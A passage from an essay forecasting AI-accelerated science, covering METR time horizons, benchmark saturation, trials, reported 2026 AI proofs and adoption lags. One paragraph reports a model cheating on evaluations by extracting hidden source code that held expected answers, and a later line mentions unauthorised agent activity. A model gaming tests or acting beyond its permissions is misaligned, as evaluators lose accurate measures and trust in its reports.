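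Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by timing newcomers, while an expert, by Naam's account, may be up to ten times as fast. Researchers probably also give harder work to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. The 80% trend is especially fragile because it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. METR's data contain a similar stall that didn't last. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record 50% horizon in late 2025 but an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes, no better than older models. Within half a year, Mythos had reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, though on a larger set of tasks.

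The success rates of OpenAI's agents are the figures closest to what someone forecasting compressed scientific progress needs, and they vary widely within a single job. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also mentions persistent trouble with planning experiments and with research judgement.

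METR tested judgement more directly in its November update, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer at once, but a computer can't do this for the choice of a research direction, which may take years to show results.

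AI models have had mixed results on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open-ended task with a clear score in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% of speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR looked for the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, AI achieves more for the same money. The results ranged from $0 to $3,300, which buys about 22 hours of a person's time at METR's rate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

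This contest is close to real AI research, and AI won only on small budgets. But in less than a year of model releases, AI went from gains indistinguishable from noise to real ones. In September, METR (2026) used a low-budget version of the speedrun to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, so the speedrun may eventually provide its own trend.

Scores also depend on how evaluators count cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at long tasks, solves 12 honestly and cheats in 6. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 60% if it counts cheating as success and 50% if it discards those attempts. Its 50% horizon would be, respectively, shorter than, longer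 than or equal to the length of those tasks. In a science without an automatic check, someone would have to notice the cheating before deciding how to count it.

### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates scores on benchmarks that are closer to particular sciences. It starts from a forecast that training compute will keep growing until 2030, then selects benchmarks on which larger models already do better and extends the trend in their scores.

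The forecasts by field are in the summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*

| Field | Main evidence | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Real bug fixes; research engineering tasks of about eight hours | AI fixes faults, adds features and solves hard but well-defined scientific programming problems by itself |
| Mathematics | School olympiads; FrontierMath | AI helps mathematicians turn sketches into formal proofs |
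| Molecular biology | Binding of small molecules to proteins; questions about laboratory protocols | AI answers open-ended protocol questions; interactions between arbitrary proteins remain uncertain |
| Weather | Comparison with traditional forecasts | AI improves further on forecasts from hours to weeks ahead |

Epoch expects AI to eventually raise productivity within research tasks by 10 to 20%. It bases the figure on software engineering, where six of seven studies found that AI increased speed or output by 20 to 70%. The seventh, arguably the most careful, found a 20% slowdown. Epoch expects few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from AI tools of 2025 or later, because those drugs were already in development.

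The method gives a minimum for what AI will be able to do, and can't predict when AGI will arrive. It covers only abilities on which AI is already improving. Scores also overstate real ability if the questions are unrepresentative or developers have tuned their models to the test. Epoch accepts the second risk because earlier benchmarks had the same problem, yet real ability rose along with the scores.

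AI has exceeded the forecast fastest in mathematics. Epoch gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as its example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. By October 2026, OpenAI had published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. In software, AI now completes test tasks much longer than the eight-hour ones Epoch used, although the success rates at OpenAI show that reliable work in a real company is still some way off.

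The 10 to 20% also looks too low for AI research, if METR is even roughly right about Anthropic. The drug forecast still stands.

### When a benchmark runs out

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. In July 2025, the best score was about 5% (two or three of 50 problems). Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September and then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

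When every model scores near zero on a test, the scores don't show how far away success is, so a forecaster in July 2025 had almost no trend to extrapolate. Near 100%, scores barely distinguish good systems from much better ones. On a test of one-hour tasks, the curve fitted to Mythos gives a score of 91% for a system with a 16-hour horizon, 99% for 160 hours and 99.8% for 1,600 hours.

Faulty questions can make it impossible to measure progress over a benchmark's last few points. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark in Epoch's report, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

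Solving Tier 4 also doesn't show when AI will master the next skill. Somebody chose each Tier 4 problem because it had an answer that a computer can check, but a research mathematician has to find a question worth asking without knowing whether anyone can answer it. Progress can be uneven even between fields with checkable answers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 points on an index of mathematics tests but 164 on the software version, three behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

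Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2027, let alone 2035, because nobody had built hard enough tests. Time horizons were meant to solve this by putting easy and hard tests on one scale, but Mythos reached the limit of METR's tasks after only 14 months.

Measurement of research judgement has barely begun. METR rated AI's test designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But these ratings have no unit comparable to hours, so forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

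## Trials and discoveries so far

METR's time horizons and most benchmark scores come from tests that AI systems complete on their own. Forecasting faster science also requires evidence of what happens when AI is used in real research. Controlled trials and the discoveries announced by AI companies both provide such evidence, but they seem at first to conflict. The trials found that AI helped little or not at all, yet in autumn 2026 AI systems produced proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

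### Controlled trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which was run for METR. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When it was allowed, developers mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

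A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 with it, while the developer estimated 80. That error matters outside the trial because much of the evidence about AI in research consists of people's estimates of their own speed, such as the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff.

METR's follow-up later in 2025, with newer tools, found a small speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate.

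A trial in laboratory biology found no clear benefit from AI either. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory procedures, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

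So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The result still shows that access to mid-2025 AI didn't make novices competent at lab work. It is weaker evidence about experienced biologists, who already have the manual skill and might use AI to choose experiments.

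Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a machine scientist in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, because agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. But good engineering with poor research fits what OpenAI has found with its own agents, which have persistent trouble planning experiments.

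A trial's results apply only to the models it tested and the people who used them. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, AI's time horizon grows 32-fold in 20 months, so the two 2025 trials don't describe the systems of late 2026. A single trial also gives no rate of improvement, which is needed to estimate the year in which a later model would pass.

Repeating the same trial with each new generation of models would measure how quickly AI's effect is changing. METR's follow-up shows that this is difficult because fewer developers agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful, and the comparison depends on those who do.

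### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid that can't be compressed, in units that make its viscosity 1, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here, u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is an outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations no longer described the fluid.

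The Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, and proving any one would settle it. In statements A and B, no blow-up happens without an outside force, while in C and D, a blow-up can happen under a smooth force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D by an unreleased model that the company described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

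The effort began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had the new model work on all the open Millennium problems, with different groups of agents working on different versions of each. They also added some easier problems, and the agents solved one of these first. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.

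OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. During the run, they also switched to a further-trained version of the model. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

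The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output while solving the problem. Ten thousand agents working the full 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of multi-agent research, cites an outside guess of about one million. The run probably cost at least as much as the million-dollar prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim.

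### How the proof works

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai have rewritten the argument for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and collapses to a point at time t = 1. The vortex obeys the equations only approximately, and the mismatch grows without limit as the collapse approaches, so a smooth outside force can't account for the mismatch.

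*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) removes the mismatch by adding fine ripples to the flow. A ripple's velocity averages out to almost nothing, but the momentum it carries does not, because momentum flow depends on products of velocities. Similarly, sin x averages to zero, but sin² x averages to one half. Ripples of the right size and direction carry exactly the momentum that the vortex lacks.

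The ripples cause smaller mismatches of their own, and further corrections reduce those. Repeating the cycle without end leaves only a smooth force. The corrections never touch the outer part of the vortex, where the speed still grows without limit:

maximum speed ≥ c × (1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

Here, c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Whenever the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this minimum rises slightly more than tenfold.

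### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI's agents built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had spent years constructing blow-ups from an infinite series of layers that produce infinite speed only in combination. Their constructions did not qualify for the prize because the outside force became too rough. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

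Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been extending that work privately using AI models from several companies. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first and that the rumour that prompted its own effort was about them.

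The dispute is over whether OpenAI also benefited from their unpublished drafts, since Buckmaster had used Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. In its announcement, the company said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a firmer position, that the company investigated and ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders don't have the training data they would need to check.

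The dispute also makes the run weaker evidence that AI can recognise for itself which famous problem is ready to be solved. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem shows that an expensive search may succeed.

### Where the proof stands

Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find its 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University.

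Their confidence rests largely on the Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this proof differs from the one in the manuscript. In one step, the manuscript claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. In another, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

Such mismatches arise because this kind of translation counts as a success as soon as Lean accepts the result. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original was sound.

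They don't claim that OpenAI's manuscript contains an error. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The theorem is therefore very probably true, but the manuscript still needs ordinary human review. Lei and Ren's account, which calls the work "a major advance", provides much of that review, although it is a preprint of more than 280 pages.

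The Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted the solution. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, still refers to "claims" and emphasises that acceptance depends on understanding as well as correctness.

### The results that followed

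On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. They covered hundreds of problems and included advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. More claims followed on 26 October. The company is withholding one of them from publication while a committee of five physicists examines it.

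The largest result came from Anthropic, where Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement had to be checked too because Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind.

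Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, which is the version of the problem most people mean. Nobody outside the team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described the two announcements. Part of the argument depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

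| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Checking so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force | 8 September | Lean proof; readable account by two outside mathematicians |
| 722 manuscripts on hundreds of problems | 6 October | Lean proofs for many |
| Kakeya conjecture (geometry) in every dimension; Exponential Time Hypothesis (computing) false | 26 October | Open to examination by experts |
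| Yang–Mills theory (physics) exists mathematically | 26 October | 1,147-page proof withheld |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force | 20 November | No outside check reported at the announcement |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Statement and Lean proof certified |

Forecasters had not expected this pace. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

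### What this shows about capability

In mathematics, which needs no physical experiments, AI systems can now solve some of the hardest problems. A model could solve the Navier–Stokes problem no later than 5 September 2026, three days before the public heard of it. That model was still in training, and only OpenAI could use it.

The conditions were unusually good for AI. People had already stated the problem precisely, and a failed attempt used only computing time. Ten thousand agents could work at once without getting in each other's way, whereas in a biology laboratory they would all be waiting for the same equipment and cells. Understanding AI also doubts that the ability to prove such theorems extends far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

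Even in mathematics, finding a proof is only part of the work, and human understanding has become the slow step, as the bottleneck formula would predict. OpenAI's system found and formalised its proof in 105 hours, a little over four days. Lei and Ren completed their readable account in November, at least 54 days after the announcement. If the system's work had taken no time, other mathematicians would have had that account only about four days sooner.

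The delay could be longer for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he hasn't mastered the parts of the argument that Claude worked out. The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, has not decided whether to award the prize and told the BBC that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The delay matters little to someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, but a great deal to mathematicians who hope to use its ideas elsewhere.

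### Wolf's objection

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubted in 2025 that systems like these would transform science. In his essay *The Einstein AI Model*, he predicted "yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These assistants would be good at answering questions but would never challenge what they had learned.

Wolf argues that schools reward students for answering other people's questions, while great scientists ask questions nobody else has thought of and doubt what everyone around them believes. Developers train and test AI the way schools train and test students. Even FrontierMath consists of questions with known answers. Both Wolf and Amodei cite the long delay before anyone turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool. Amodei blames a shortage of talent, but Wolf says that the discovery needed a new question and that training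 a model to give correct answers doesn't teach it to ask one.

Nobody had proved the theorems in the 2026 results before, so AI can do more than repeat known answers. The originality of the methods is harder to judge. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine wrote that OpenAI's proof drew clearly on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. After working through the proof, Lei and Ren described a different mechanism. Constructions in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's tradition amplify finer and finer layers, each building on the flow before it. OpenAI's proof begins with a collapsing vortex and uses ripples to supply the missing momentum. Mathematicians had long used ripples to produce a desired average effect in fluid equations, so the agents seem to have combined known ideas in a new way, as much good human research does.

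The Riemann proof is weaker evidence that AI can set its own direction. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then overtook him and supplied key steps. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. Understanding AI reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either.

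Wolf's central point still stands, because people posed every one of the famous problems. Relying on people for questions could limit how long a period of fast progress lasts. Suppose AI answers questions at ten times the old pace, while people keep asking them at the old pace. Over ten years, AI would answer a century's worth of questions but people would supply only ten years' worth, so the field would need a backlog of 90 years' worth. Mathematics may have such a backlog, but a field whose progress depends on noticing that an accepted theory is wrong probably doesn't.

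### AI in everyday research

AI's contribution is harder to identify outside mathematics. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the case is evidence that AI can work usefully with unpublished human results, but much weaker evidence that it can make discoveries independently. A laboratory can confirm that an enzyme exists, but establishing who had the idea would require a full record of the prompts.

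In November, OpenAI published a much broader study of how researchers use its models, based on 580,186 messages from 1,819 researchers and a survey of 251. That is enough messages to learn what these researchers ask for. But the messages come only from people who chose to use the product, and researchers who tried it and gave up will have sent few. OpenAI also sells the product, so it has an interest in the result.

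Messages don't show whether a project finished sooner than it would have without AI. Researchers can give their own estimates in a survey, but the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. OpenAI could get a better answer by giving access to randomly chosen laboratories and comparing how long projects take there and at laboratories without access.

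AI companies also measure AI's role in their own research. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Yet the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Those two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain could be higher. But Claude may lead a task without finishing it faster, and the share of tasks it leads may differ from the share of time those tasks take. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, but the confidence interval includes values above and below 2, so the estimate doesn't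 establish whether the pace has doubled.

### More papers or more progress

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their scepticism about claims made for AI, argued in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that more research does not necessarily bring more progress. The annual number of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. If a field is held back by how fast its members can absorb and test new ideas, AI that writes more papers adds to their backlog. It can slow the field further if the extra papers contain errors that others have to find.

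OpenAI's October release left mathematicians with 722 manuscripts to check. If each took a specialist two weeks, the whole set would take about 30 working years. Lean reduces that work by confirming that theorems are true, but it can't identify which ones matter. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October complained about papers that people can barely read and about AI companies keeping the details of their results secret, and they feared an illusion of progress. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already warned in an open letter that the race between these companies threatened the purpose of the subject.

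The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that a hypothetical field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and other researchers later build on 100 of them. With AI, it publishes 3,000, and others build on 110. The field is three times as fast by number of papers, but its compression factor is closer to 1.1 because the number of papers that others build on has risen by only 10%.

A better measure would count only findings that an independent group has confirmed and that other researchers have used within, say, five years. Citations alone aren't enough, because AI can write those too. Researchers could also hold the result constant and measure the effort it takes to achieve, as Bloom and his co-authors did. If AI is speeding up science, the same improvement should take less time without a matching rise in spending. Specialists could compare the best discoveries of different years without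 knowing which involved AI.

All of these measures take time. Under the five-year rule, nobody could finish counting the useful discoveries of 2035 until the end of 2040.

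## From a capable system to faster science

Once a system can do a scientist's work, laboratories still have to get access to it, learn to use it and finish the experiments it suggests. If such a system is built in the early 2030s, whether it speeds up science by 2035 depends on how long these steps take. With earlier technologies, such lags have ranged from under two years to more than forty.

### Lags in the historical record

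In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David examined how long American factories took to benefit from electricity. The first central power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth jumped only in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first stations opened.

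Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through shafts and belts, and many owners at first swapped the engine for a large electric motor. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work. That usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money.

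A laboratory that gives its staff an AI assistant and changes nothing else is in a similar position to a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor and kept its old layout. If the large gains require robots that run experiments day and night, somebody has to pay for new laboratories first.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over about two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread to countries faster. The average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the wait for a well-funded laboratory in a rich country. But it measures only the time until a country first uses a technology, and wide use takes longer.

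Medical research is usually said to take 17 years to reach practice. The figure comes from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who calculated in 2000 that about 14% of original research findings reach patients, after that long on average. Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed the evidence in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011). Several studies had arrived at a similar number, but they had measured the delay between different events, so their agreement means less than it seems to.

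These numbers can't be copied into a forecast about AI. They are most useful for showing why a forecast should state where the lag begins and ends. David measured the factory lag up to the jump in productivity, but it would have been a few years if he had measured it to the first motor.

### One AI-discovered drug

Drug development has better data because companies must register their trials and regulators record approvals. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade association, published averages for 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021):

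| Stage | Average time | Chance of reaching the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: safety, in small groups | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II: first evidence that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III: large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole sequence | 10.5 years | 8% |

Steven Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated that the work before human trials takes about 5.5 years. Adding about 10.5 years for the trials gives a total of 16 years. If AI made the early work ten times as fast but did not shorten the trials, the total would fall to about 11 years, so drug development would be 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

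AI could do more by choosing better candidates. If it doubled the Phase II success rate, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many approved drugs. Each drug would still need 10.5 years of trials and review, so approvals would double only after most of that time had passed.

Rentosertib is one example. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Researchers had paid little attention to TNIK as a target for this disease.

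Feng Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that it had taken about 18 months to get from a target to a preclinical candidate, the molecule chosen for safety testing before human trials. The company says this stage takes 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods.

| Step | Time | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target to preclinical candidate | About 18 months, 2019 to early 2021 | Yes, by 1 to 2.5 years on the company's comparison |
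| Safety tests and Phase I | 2021 to 2022 | No clear evidence |
| Phase IIa, 71 patients treated for 12 weeks | From 2023, results published in 2025 | No clear evidence |
| Phase III, 320 patients treated for 52 weeks | From July 2026 | Not the year of treatment |
| Approval | 2029 to 2030 if all goes well | Unknown |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III dose in a September release. In it, the trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, estimated that approval would take three to four years from the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions". On that estimate, the whole project would take ten or eleven years. It would have taken 1 to 2.5 years longer without AI, so AI would have made it roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

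The company also saved time by omitting a trial. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that rentosertib went from Phase IIa to Phase III in China, skipping Phase IIb. This saved time because of a decision about how much evidence to gather before Phase III, and a company could make the same decision for a drug that chemists had found without AI.

It also leaves more for Phase III to establish. After 12 weeks in Phase IIa, patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. But each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. Another drug for the same disease, pamrevlumab, looked promising in Phase II but failed in Phase III in 2023. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*,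 47 Chinese centres will take part in the new trial, which will measure how fast lung capacity declines over a year.

About three years passed between the first doses in Phase IIa and the start of Phase III, although each patient's treatment lasted only 12 weeks. The rest of the time went to work such as recruiting patients, analysing results and preparing the next trial. AI could help speed up much of that work, if hospitals and regulators allow it.

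Rentosertib is also a reason not to judge AI's contribution by speed alone. Without AI, it might have been many years before researchers tried to treat this disease by targeting TNIK. If the drug works, patients will have a treatment that speeding up the old process might never have produced.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for long lags in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They split the path from idea to effect into four processes:

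- **Invention** produces new methods and capabilities, such as a better language model.
- **Innovation** turns them into products that people can use for a particular job.
- **Adoption** is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- **Diffusion** is the spread of that use through society, along with the changes in organisations and laws that make it worthwhile.

In science, an invention might be a model that can plan experiments, and an innovation might be software that connects the model to laboratory equipment. Adoption happens when a laboratory buys the software. Diffusion is complete when most laboratories have the software and have changed their staffing, budgets and buildings to suit it. RAND's three stages also separate capability from effect, but Narayanan and Kapoor put more emphasis on what determines the speed of each process.

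A developer can improve a model in months because the work happens inside one company. Turning the model into a product takes longer because a system that usually succeeds on a test can still be too unreliable to sell, as driverless cars were for years. Adoption depends on people learning new skills, and diffusion depends on institutions, which change even more slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that caution slows adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Such failures give hospitals a good reason to test the next tool for longer.

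One reply is that AI can spread faster than electricity did, because a developer can update a model for every customer overnight, whereas electrification required millions of motors. This removes the delay in delivering AI, but a laboratory still has to connect it to instruments, give it access to data and check its work. The reply is strongest in mathematics, where a researcher needs little more than an account with an AI service.

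Optimists also point to how quickly people adopted chatbots. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, and that it had spread faster than personal computers did in their early years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that buying a computer cost far more than opening a chatbot, and that most people used AI only lightly. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

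Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that more capable AI would be easier to adopt. Today's models need people to build tools and routines around them. He expects a later system to join a company as a "drop-in remote worker" who could read the documents, learn the software and ask colleagues for help. Such a system could also write the code that connects it to a laboratory's robots. If he is right, adoption lags measured with weaker AI will overestimate the lags for stronger AI.

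His argument accounts for the technical work of installing an agent better than for getting permission to install it. A laboratory has to trust a system before letting it act freely, and the abilities that would let an agent install itself also make it riskier to give it access. AI agents gave organisations reasons for distrust in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

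The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that research laboratories may adopt AI much sooner than the rest of the economy. Laboratories employ people who like new methods, and a bad suggestion there usually leads to a failed experiment rather than a patient's death. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a blind test against other methods in November 2020. The company released the code and a database in July 2021. A year later, less than two years after the test, it reported that more than 500,000 researchers had used the database.

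AlphaFold solved one well-defined problem and fitted into work biologists were already doing. They would have to change more to use a system that redesigned the whole research process. The AlphaFold example also covers only adoption by researchers, and finding a protein structure in an afternoon doesn't shorten a drug trial. So the lag may be a year or two for research that stays inside the laboratory, while medicine keeps the long lags that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

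### Models that developers hold back

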